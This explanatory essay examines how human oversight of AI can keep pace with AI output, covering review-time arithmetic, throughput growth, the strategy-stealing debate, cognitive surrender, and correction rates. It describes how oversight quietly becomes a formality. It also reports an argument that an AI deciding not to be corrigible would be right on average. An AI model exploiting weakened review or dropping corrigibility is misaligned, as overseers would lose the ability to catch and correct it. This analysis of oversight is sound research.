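# Raising human oversight capacity over AI: AI assistance, more overseers and cognitive enhancement

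## What is human oversight capacity, and how might it be raised?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what AI systems do, judge whether it is right, and correct or stop it when it is not. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. Oversight capacity is the total human time available for review, combined with the quality of the judgments people make in that time. This capacity grows slowly while AI systems produce several times more work each year, so people have looked for ways to raise it. AI tools could help reviewers, organisations could add more reviewers, or reviewers could improve through training or more direct cognitive enhancement. The main alternative is to leave capacity as it is and check only a sample of the work.

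Programmers ran into the shortage early. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software largely by itself, and one person can start many of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer named Kai who keeps three or four sessions of the company's agent, Claude Code, running in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, because he doesn't want to approve each step. He still reviews work that affects other teams himself. Simon Willison, a software engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, at first doubted the point of running several agents at once, because somebody has to review AI-written code and keeping up with one model was hard enough. If Kai ran a dozen sessions, he could approve everything they produced and still be overseeing very little of it.

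### Overseeing and signing

An overseer is a person who reviews AI work and has the authority to change or stop it. To oversee a particular decision, they must see what the AI did, understand it well enough to notice a fault, form their own judgment, and be able to change the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list (usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, and a means of changing the result) and describes approval without these conditions as largely a formality.

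The European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or disregard them where necessary, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list these duties in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and object that rules of this kind do little to address whether a person could realistically perform them all at every decision point.

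There is some evidence that human oversight falls short in practice. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where the text of one permission prompt was changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

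Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so engineers guarding a live system may well do better, though they would have to do much better to match the classifier. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for its individual and team subscribers. This is open delegation, a deliberate, known and revocable decision to let the AI decide a class of cases. The sessions where people clicked through show a quiet transfer of judgment, in which a person still formally decides but the AI settles the outcome, without anyone having chosen to delegate. The experiment suggests that most of the human checking had already stopped before the default changed.

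Spending longer on a review doesn't guarantee that it works, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks and never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They heard of a similar shortcut in daily work, where developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also described oversight that a count of approvals would miss. They set limits before the agent started and planned the task with it, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result.

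### The arithmetic of review time

One line of bookkeeping ties the supply of human time to the demand for it:

N × m = s × h × T

The time people have for review each day, N × m, equals the time review uses, s × T × h. N is the number of overseers, and m is the minutes each has for review per day. T is AI throughput, the number of decisions or pieces of work that AI systems produce per day. The reviewed share, s, is the fraction of these that a person examines, and h is the human minutes each reviewed decision takes. Keeping s constant as T grows requires raising N or m, or lowering h.

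Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a similar condition, that substantive review is possible only while the volume of submissions, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, stays within reviewers' capacity. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions such as patent offices and courts. The equation above is weaker because it holds by definition, so long as m counts only the minutes people actually spend reviewing, and it leaves out the quality of their decisions.

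Take a team of ten engineers who each set aside 240 minutes a day for review, 2,400 in all. Each runs a dozen agents and each agent finishes four changes a day, so T is 480. At ten minutes a change the team can examine 240 of them, half the output. If the output triples over the next year to 1,440 changes a day, the same 240 reviews cover a sixth. Each proposal acts on the equation at a different point:

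| Proposal | Term it changes | The team at 1,440 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Lowers h | At 5 minutes a change, the team reviews 480, or a third |
| Recruitment | Raises N | Twenty engineers reviewing at the old speed also reach a third |
| Enhancement | Lowers h, or improves the judgment | At 8 minutes a change, the team reviews 300, about a fifth; or it still reviews a sixth and misses fewer faults |
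| Sampling | Lowers s on purpose | The team picks 120 changes, one in twelve, and gives each of them 20 minutes |

Those numbers are invented, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites real ones from READY, an evaluation that measures how much human review AI systems need. READY compared two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, about a third more. An organisation therefore can't work out the share it needs to review, s, from a benchmark accuracy score.

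Suppose the team's manager insists that a person approve every change, which fixes s at 1. Without extra minutes for review, h must fall from five minutes a change to 100 seconds after the tripling, and to 33 seconds a year later if output triples again. Reports on the team's work would not reveal a problem, because the figures are the same whether h falls because a tool made the changes easier to grasp or because people stopped reading them. Research on patent offices that Naito cites found that when a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem, listing oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among their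 concerns about interacting agents.

### How fixed is human time?

N × m is not literally fixed, though people who worry about oversight often treat it as if it were. An organisation can raise it by hiring, paying more, giving more hours to review, training people, or moving them over from work that AI has taken on.

Human time is nearly fixed compared with T. The world's population grows by about 1% a year, and the day stays the same length. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly. A company, by contrast, can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing. Suppose that one worker in a thousand reviews AI output today. If every worker joined in, the number of reviewers would rise a thousandfold, but if T tripled every year, it would grow by as much in a little over six years.

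The quality of oversight can also decline. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so an extra hour of oversight may be worth less than the hour before it. Mitchell and colleagues expect skills to decay over longer periods. They draw on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when it fails. Kulveit and colleagues add that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms and workers have less economic reason to invest in the skills that work requires. The number of people able to judge AI work could then shrink just as demand for them grows.

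### If every AI did as its owner asked

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human oversight would still matter a great deal if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their owners wanted. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. When AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI decide. Human decision-making comes to look like an inefficiency or a security risk, and people gradually lose the influence that came from being needed. The system as a whole can drift away from human interests even if each AI follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues regard laws that mandate human oversight as mostly a stopgap, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round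 it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, questions the use of an overseer who doesn't understand what is happening, is often the main source of delay, and will probably lose the job for arguing.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. People who own capital or hold high office would still command aligned AI, could ask it what was likely to happen, and are few enough to coordinate. This reasoning is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can match whatever an AI rival could do. A small group would therefore probably hold most of the power, which is described as a serious but different risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI is a loss, given how selfish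 and incompetent people can be.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity loses out. It does less to settle the worry about oversight, because it assumes that AI advisers tell the truth, and somebody has to be able to check that they do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separately objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have redirected technologies before. Oversight laws are arguably a product of such resistance, but if the reviews they require are only a formality, the resistance has achieved less than it appears to.

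### Two tests for any proposal

A gain in capacity may or may not keep pace with T. A one-off gain raises capacity once, by a fixed factor, after which AI throughput catches up; a scaling gain keeps growing as throughput grows. Naito works out how long a one-off gain lasts. If the load on reviewers grows by a fraction g each year and capacity rises once by a factor κ and is otherwise flat, the gain postpones overload by

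ln κ / ln(1 + g) years.

Doubling capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth in the load if the load grows 30% a year, but less than eight months if it triples every year. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load offsets only 11.4 years of growth at the first rate and under three years at the second. To keep up indefinitely, capacity has to compound at least as fast as the load.

Naito counts hiring, training and any AI assistance that speeds reviewers up by a bounded factor as one-off gains. But the speedup from AI assistance might not have to be bounded. Review tools could improve as quickly as the systems they help people check, in which case h would keep falling.

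For the ten engineers to keep reviewing half of an output that triples yearly, with no new staff, h has to drop from ten minutes to 22 seconds within three years. That is too short to understand an unfamiliar code change, so the engineers would be reading something an AI had prepared, perhaps a summary or a verdict. Their approval would count as their own judgment only if they could tell from that material when the AI was wrong.

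Another way to raise oversight capacity is to have one human judgment cover many AI decisions. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, thinks supervision is already moving in that direction. A supervisor may be able to watch one agent in detail but cannot watch hundreds that way, so the job becomes choosing which agents to scrutinize and setting the conditions under which an agent must stop and ask.

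Leaving the judgment to the AI doesn't by itself make a proposal bad. Anthropic's classifier caught far more than the testers did, and users can switch it off. Anthropic also still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the classifier's approvals should no longer be counted as human review.

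## How fast does AI output outgrow human review?

Nobody counts the decisions AI systems make, so estimates of how fast AI throughput grows rely on things that are easier to count, mostly chips, text and code. Most of these have recently grown between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, so the yearly tripling in the example of the ten engineers was a fairly modest guess.

### Growth in AI work

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do if they all ran agents. This capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and much of the difference came from newer chips that run agents more efficiently. Li expects capacity to grow more slowly in future, and growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch's Josh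 You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

Capacity only limits use, since chips can stand idle, but actual use seems to have grown at least as quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand for tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Supply was growing 3.4 times a year for a model of fixed size, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed had been growing about tenfold. Google's later figures suggest slower growth. Chief executive Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that direct requests from other companies' software to Google's models reached about 22 billion tokens a minute in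 July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By late October the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, which means it doubled in six months, a rate of fourfold a year.

Some groups are far ahead of the average. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by valuing the agents' work at list prices. Twelve monthly doublings would increase use about 4,000-fold, so this growth can't go on for long.

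The best evidence from a single organisation is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Output per engineer had been flat until the end of 2024, so the whole increase took about a year and a half, a rate of more than fourfold a year. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The eightfold figure may still be more useful for oversight, because reviewers have to read all the code, including the padding.

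Other programmers seem to be on a similar path. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion over the year. People make some of those commits themselves, so the number is only a rough guide to AI output.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if they can't keep up with Claude. It also reports that code review has already become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this automated reviewer on old changes, it flagged about a third of the bugs that had got past engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, but small compared with the growth in code. If eight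 times as much code contained bugs at the old rate, and the new reviewer stopped a third of them, more than five times as many bugs would still get through.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run today's most capable models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If all of them switched to supervising agents, each would oversee the equivalent of one to seven full-time employees, no more than many managers handle now. But agents can work much faster than people, and with cheaper models the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion workers, or 80 for each supervisor. Li and Bye also caution that demand may not fill all this capacity.

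### How long would it take to read?

A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour. Google's models process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its consumer and developer products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Reading one month's tokens would take 160 billion hours, or a month of full-time work for a billion people. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers. Reading those would take everyone alive more than two and a half hours a day.

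Fortunately, people don't need to read most tokens. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, written about an earlier total, argues that such numbers mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real use. Most tokens are input. Epoch AI models an ordinary request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and an agent's coding request as 25,000 input and 1,000 output. Much of the input is existing text or the agent's own earlier work, which it reprocesses at every step. If Google's traffic had the same ratio as an ordinary request, reading the output alone would still take about 110 million people working full time. But much of that output is the model's intermediate work, or answers to searches, which the people searching read anyway.

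An overseer needs to see an AI's decision and enough evidence to judge it. If that came to one token in a thousand, reviewing Google's traffic would take about a million people working full-time, assuming they read code and contracts as fast as ordinary prose. That fraction is a guess, and the number of reviewers needed is proportional to it. But for any fixed fraction, the number of reviewers has to grow as fast as the number of tokens.

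The fraction might fall, because agents spend more tokens on each task as the tasks get longer. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of task models complete reliably has doubled roughly every four months. In March 2024, Claude managed tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it managed twelve-hour tasks. An overseer then has fewer pieces of work to approve, but each would take a person more than a working day to produce and takes longer to review. In the equation for review time, T grows more slowly while h rises, and total review time depends on their product.

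### What a one-off gain buys

Suppose AI throughput grows 4.6-fold a year, in line with the capacity to run agents, and a team begins by reviewing everything. If its review time stays the same, it covers 22% of the output after one year, 5% after two and 1% after three. By Naito's formula for how long a one-off gain lasts, the gain from doubling the reviewers lasts about five months, and a tenfold gain lasts about eighteen months. The table repeats the calculation with the growth rates for chip sales and tokens.

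| Yearly growth in AI throughput | Reviewed share after one, two and three years | Time bought by doubling capacity | Time bought by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (computing power sold) | 40%, 16%, 6% | 9 months | 30 months |
| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | 22%, 5%, 1% | 5 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold (tokens processed) | 10%, 1%, 0.1% | Under 4 months | 12 months |

These figures are generous because they hold only if the gain arrives at once and reviewers stay as attentive in the third year as in the first. At 4.6-fold growth, an organisation that takes six months to recruit and train a second team of reviewers will review a slightly smaller share of AI output when they start than when it decided to hire them.

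Separate gains in review capacity multiply, so an organisation that doubled its reviewers, halved the time each review took with a better tool, and raised reviewers' output by a quarter through training would have five times the capacity. AI output would also grow fivefold in a little under 13 months if it grew 4.6-fold a year, or in 21 months if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

How growth slows matters more in the long run than how fast it is today. If throughput grew 4.6-fold this year, by the square root of that (2.1-fold) next year, and by the square root of the previous year's factor each year after, it would level off at about 21 times its present volume. One-off gains in review capacity that multiplied to 21 would then be enough permanently. If growth instead settled at 2.5-fold a year, no one-off gain of any size would be enough. Both paths fit the expectation that the pace will slow.

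### The cost of waiting for people

Even a team with enough reviewers has to wait for them. Anthropic describes the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace. Suppose a share b of a job's original working time must stay human, and AI does the rest k times faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes b + (1 − b)/k, so the speed-up is

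1 / (b + (1 − b)/k).

As k grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/b. If humans must still spend a tenth of the original working time on a job, it can be done at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes.

In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If the engineer had spent ten minutes reviewing each fix, review would have taken about 133 hours. Four working years is roughly 8,000 hours, so b would be 1.7% and the speed-up could not exceed 60. If the agents took 40 hours to write the fixes, the job would take 173 hours with review, and an owner who skipped review would finish about four times sooner. If the agents were ten times faster, the job would take 137 hours with review and four without. As AI improves, human time makes up a growing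 share of the total, and an owner gets a larger speed-up by cutting it.

Agents can start on the next job while one awaits review, so they needn't sit idle. That works as long as the reviewers clear the queue. Ten engineers who can review 240 changes a day between them will approve at most 240, whether their agents produce 480 or 4,800. Owners can also release the work first and review it afterwards, which suits changes they can undo.

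Review adds little delay when another step is much slower. Anthropic gives the example of learning what a drug does over decades of use, which more intelligence can't speed up. If a drug trial takes fifty weeks and a review adds two, the review slows the developer by 4%. A rival that skips the review still has to wait for the trial, even with much faster AI. Software has few delays of this kind, which is part of why programmers ran into the shortage of human review first.

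### Could careful owners keep their share?

Delays like these could cost careful owners their influence over the years. Paul Christiano gives a reason for hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one and gain about as much. Influence here means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful whatever its holder eventually wants. The name comes from game theory, where a player in some symmetric games can use any winning strategy the opponent has.

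Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. We can think of those people as 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as that AI, each should end up with about as much, and people as a whole keep 99%. Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments. It could fail, for instance, if people gave their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

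Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, objected in the comments that the assumption fits poorly with the kind of AI Christiano hoped to build. That AI would be corrigible, meaning that people could correct it, and would defer to its user's short-term preferences. But users make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with them will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned rivals can exploit those mistakes. Dai added that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand.

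Christiano replied that the user's preferences were broader than Dai supposed. The user would give the AI a broad goal rather than tell it to start a car company on the grounds that car companies are said to be profitable. They would ask it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits, or to acquire flexible influence they could use later. An AI with instructions like these is free to adopt any strategy its rivals find.

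Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier descriptions had been much narrower, with examples such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a particular bug. Dai suspected that the argument relied on narrow preferences to make the AI look safe and on broad ones to make it look competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions belonged to one step of the training process. The deployed AI would learn from an even smarter AI and serve the preferences that users would have on reflection, which can differ from what they ask for. If a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, Christiano expected it to be right on average.

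This answers the charge that a deferential AI can't compete, but it leaves little for an overseer to do. The user sets a goal and keeps control of the proceeds, while the AI decides nearly everything in between by estimating what the user would want. Another commenter, riceissa, distinguished plans that a person can understand unaided from plans that a person can evaluate only by following some procedure with the help of AI assistants. Dai added that such a procedure might return a score for the plan without the person understanding the reasons behind it. Owners who accept such scores might keep pace with an unaligned rival if the assistants are reliable. Dai's objection seems right for owners who want to understand each important decision before it takes effect.

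### When does review repay the delay?

A careful owner who always runs a few months behind loses very little. Suppose again that the careful side holds 99% of resources and the careless side 1%. If both grow 50% a year but the careful side runs six months behind, its share slips to 98.8% and stays there. If review instead limits the careful side's growth to 20% a year while the other side still grows 50%, the careless side overtakes it after about 21 years. Slower growth is the greater danger where each round of work builds on the last and has to wait for review, as in AI development. Christiano and Dai disagreed about a similar case, in which unaligned AIs care more about the long term than people do. Christiano thought the AIs would gain a one-time advantage, and Dai answered that even this could make people lose much of what the future might hold.

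Careless owners have accidents, which is a reason to review. But at those growth rates, a careless owner's expected growth would fall to the careful owner's 20% only if the careless owner had a 20% chance of losing everything each year. Few businesses run risks that large. And if there are many careless owners, those that avoid accidents still overtake the careful ones, even though others go under.

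The same weighing applies to a single decision. Leaving delay aside, a review pays for itself when

p × c × L > the cost of the review,

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the correction rate, meaning how often people are right on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $17 in an engineer's time, not counting whatever extra pay it takes to keep reviewers attentive. If one change in a hundred is faulty and the engineer catches half the faults, review pays when a typical fault would cost more than about $3,300. If the engineer catches only 13.6% of them, the rate at which the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, a fault has to cost more than $12,000. And if the AI improves until one change in a thousand is faulty, the engineer who catches half breaks even at about $33,000.

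More reliable AI therefore makes reviewing routine work hard to justify, but review can still be worthwhile where a fault would be very expensive or impossible to undo. The owner needs an estimate of p to know which case applies, and somebody has to check the work to get one. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, and treats this as evidence that the code works. The rate would also fall if engineers were paying less attention.

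Owners also tend to count only the losses that fall on them. When the harm would fall on customers or strangers, review may be worth its cost to society but not to the owner, especially if rivals have stopped reviewing. A rule requiring every competitor to review would remove the disadvantage of being the first to do so. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to slowing AI development as a whole. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A shared rule on review would also need verification, and inspectors would have to check that someone had read the work as well as approved it.

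## How can we tell when judgment has passed to the AI?

An engineer who studies a code change before approving it leaves the same log entry as one who approves it unread, so we need evidence beyond approval records to tell whether judgment has passed to the AI.

Open delegation is the easier state to recognise, because somebody chose it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of settling an important matter by tossing a coin. Whoever does this knows that the result will be random and can't blame the coin afterwards. Airline pilots are a more useful example. When two aircraft come dangerously close, pilots defer by default to a collision avoidance system, because they have only a split second. They can override it, and standing policies set out when they should.

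In a quiet transfer, nobody made that earlier choice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, similarly distinguish offloading, where someone deliberately hands a task to a tool such as a calculator, from what they call cognitive surrender, where someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no checking. They warn that people who surrender may not know when or why they deferred, so asking overseers whether they made up their own minds is unlikely to settle whether they did.

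### Where judgment can pass

Automation researchers divide a decision into stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) traces this scheme to work that predates today's AI. An AI can take over one or more of the early stages while a person keeps the last one.

Judgment can pass to the AI through the choice of which cases reach a person. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people check only the exceptions. Cherny thinks Anthropic is moving towards this stage, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Whatever decides which cases count as exceptions also decides which ones nobody checks. If that choice depends on the AI's own confidence,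 errors the AI is sure about may never reach an overseer, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Judgment can also pass to the AI when an overseer relies on it for the facts. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks colleagues increasingly depend on AI models "even to perceive the world". An overseer who reads only a model's account of its work can check whether the account makes sense, but not whether it leaves something out.

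How the options are presented also matters. Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about AI deception and 16% of the time on questions about emotional intelligence. Both rates are lower than random picking would give. Perhaps the model's rationale for its preferred answer was more persuasive, or perhaps people and models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

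The most familiar way for judgment to pass to the AI is through a suggested verdict, which can take over more of a task than its designers intended. Another method that Shi and colleagues tested was meant to leave the uncertain parts of a question to a person. A model split each question into subtasks and filled in the ones it was confident about. On questions about world cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly had finished answers to review.

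The last point is the standard an overseer applies. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that fluent AI writing leads people to stop checking an answer once it sounds right, whereas before they would have waited until it had survived a test. Someone who reads AI-written code all day might likewise come to treat its patterns as normal. This shift is hard to notice because the overseer still personally compares each piece of work with a standard.

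### Correction and confirmation rates

The correction rate, q0, has a counterpart for the cases the AI gets right, the confirmation rate, q1. Shi and colleagues measure both:

q0 = Pr(human right | AI wrong)

q1 = Pr(human right | AI right)

If the AI is right in a share a of all cases, and people are right in a share q1 of those cases and a share q0 of the rest, then people's overall accuracy is a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0. When a is large, overall accuracy depends mostly on q1, so it is a poor measure of whether people catch the AI's errors.

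The table works through an invented example of 1,000 decisions, of which the AI gets 700 right.

| | AI alone | Unaided people | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 700 the AI gets right | 700 | 525 (q1 = 75%) | 665 (q1 = 95%) |
| Right, of the 300 the AI gets wrong | 0 | 120 (q0 = 40%) | 45 (q0 = 15%) |
| Right in total | 700 | 645 | 710 |

AI help adds 65 correct decisions, but people now correct only 45 of the AI's errors, down from 120. A manager who tracks only accuracy would miss this weakening of oversight. Shi and colleagues found the same combination of higher accuracy and weaker oversight among real raters with one of their two forms of assistance.

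Deference explains only part of this change. If the unaided people had accepted the AI's answer on a random 62.5% of cases and judged the others as before, their correction rate would also have been 15%. Their confirmation rate would have been about 91%, and they would have got 679 decisions right. The aided people got 710 right, so the help also improved some of their judgments.

Which group an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The unaided people leave 180 AI errors uncorrected and override 175 correct answers, while those with help leave 255 errors uncorrected and override only 35 correct answers. If an uncorrected error does more than about twice as much harm as a needless override, the unaided people do less harm overall. Permission prompts for a coding agent probably meet this condition, since refusing a harmless command wastes a minute and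 approving a dangerous one could destroy a database.

The override rate is much easier to collect, but it would be misleading here. If these were yes-or-no decisions, the unaided people would override the AI 295 times, close to the 300 overrides a perfect overseer would make, but 175 of the 295 would be mistakes. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. The aided people override 8% of decisions, which is far too few for this AI but would be too many for one that is right 99% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues add that the intervention rates Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't distinguish people who understood the code from people who only reacted when the output looked wrong or a run failed.

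Working out q0 requires knowing the right answers. An organisation can use old cases whose outcomes are now clear, or plant faults, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. A low correction rate doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone, because people and AI may find the same cases hard.

### When following the AI is correct

In the example, the unaided people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. People who review an AI's answers improve the total only while they correct more errors than they introduce:

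(1 − a) × q0 > a × (1 − q1)

This holds for the unaided people until the AI is right about 62% of the time, and for the aided people until it is right about 75% of the time. If the AI improved to 95% and the aided people's rates stayed the same, they would correct about 8 errors in every 1,000 decisions and change about 48 correct answers to wrong ones. Urging them to override more often would probably make the results worse.

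Real reviewers are sometimes in this position. In tests by Shi and colleagues, groups of three unaided raters were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. The gap is wider on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly and the leading model about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). An expert who overruled that model whenever they disagreed would usually be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is statistically superior. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly count trusting a system that works well as part of good oversight, since human intervention introduces its own errors.

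This is a good argument for open delegation but a much weaker one for a quiet transfer, because somebody must first have established that the AI is better at this kind of case, and must notice if that stops being true. Human judgment also still has value when the AI is more accurate on average. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or the model would have been right on 78% of the items in that study, compared with 65% for the model alone. Nobody could always know that, but the difference shows that the raters had information the model lacked.

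### Changing the advice

A direct way to test the AI's influence is to change its advice, hold the facts fixed, and count the decisions that change. In a laboratory test of this kind, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the chatbot would give the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation either way.

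People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Switching the advice from wrong to right therefore changed the result for about 40 in every 100 answers, although people consulted the chatbot only a little over half the time. When they consulted it, they followed wrong advice in about four cases out of five. The questions the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, though they might explain a low q0.

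Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from about 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback after each question, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

These were puzzles rather than real decisions, and few AI products give wrong answers half the time. A sensible person changes their answer when a reliable adviser does, so a large effect doesn't prove a fault. Following the advice is more worrying when it is wrong and the person has everything they need to see that. Nearly all the participants could probably have checked the arithmetic on questions like these.

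The test also misses any transfer that happened earlier. It holds fixed the cases that reach the overseer and the facts they see, and the AI may have selected both. An overseer could ignore every suggested verdict and still approve whatever a misleading file supports. Detecting this would require other swaps, such as giving two overseers different summaries of the same case, or sending them some cases the AI hadn't flagged. An organisation would have to run most of these tests on closed cases, because it could hardly give its staff deliberately bad advice about a live one.

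### Understanding without the AI

An overseer might resist bad advice today and still be helpless when something unusual goes wrong. Lin and colleagues propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep to oversee it meaningfully. The person must be able to find faults in plausible-looking output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for the loss of another.

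They would test all of this without AI help. A programmer might diagnose a bug the examiner planted, and a doctor might review a medical chart containing deliberate errors. Neither has to be able to do the whole job by hand. The programmer can forget a language's syntax, for instance, but has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail.

A good reason to test overseers without the AI is that they may feel most confident that they are following the work when they understand it least. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a note-taking experiment, where students rated the most automated tool easiest to use but had the poorest comprehension when using it.

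Lin and colleagues also expect everything to seem normal for a long time, then oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue for this but do not measure it. An organisation that adopted the idea would have to set its own pass mark.

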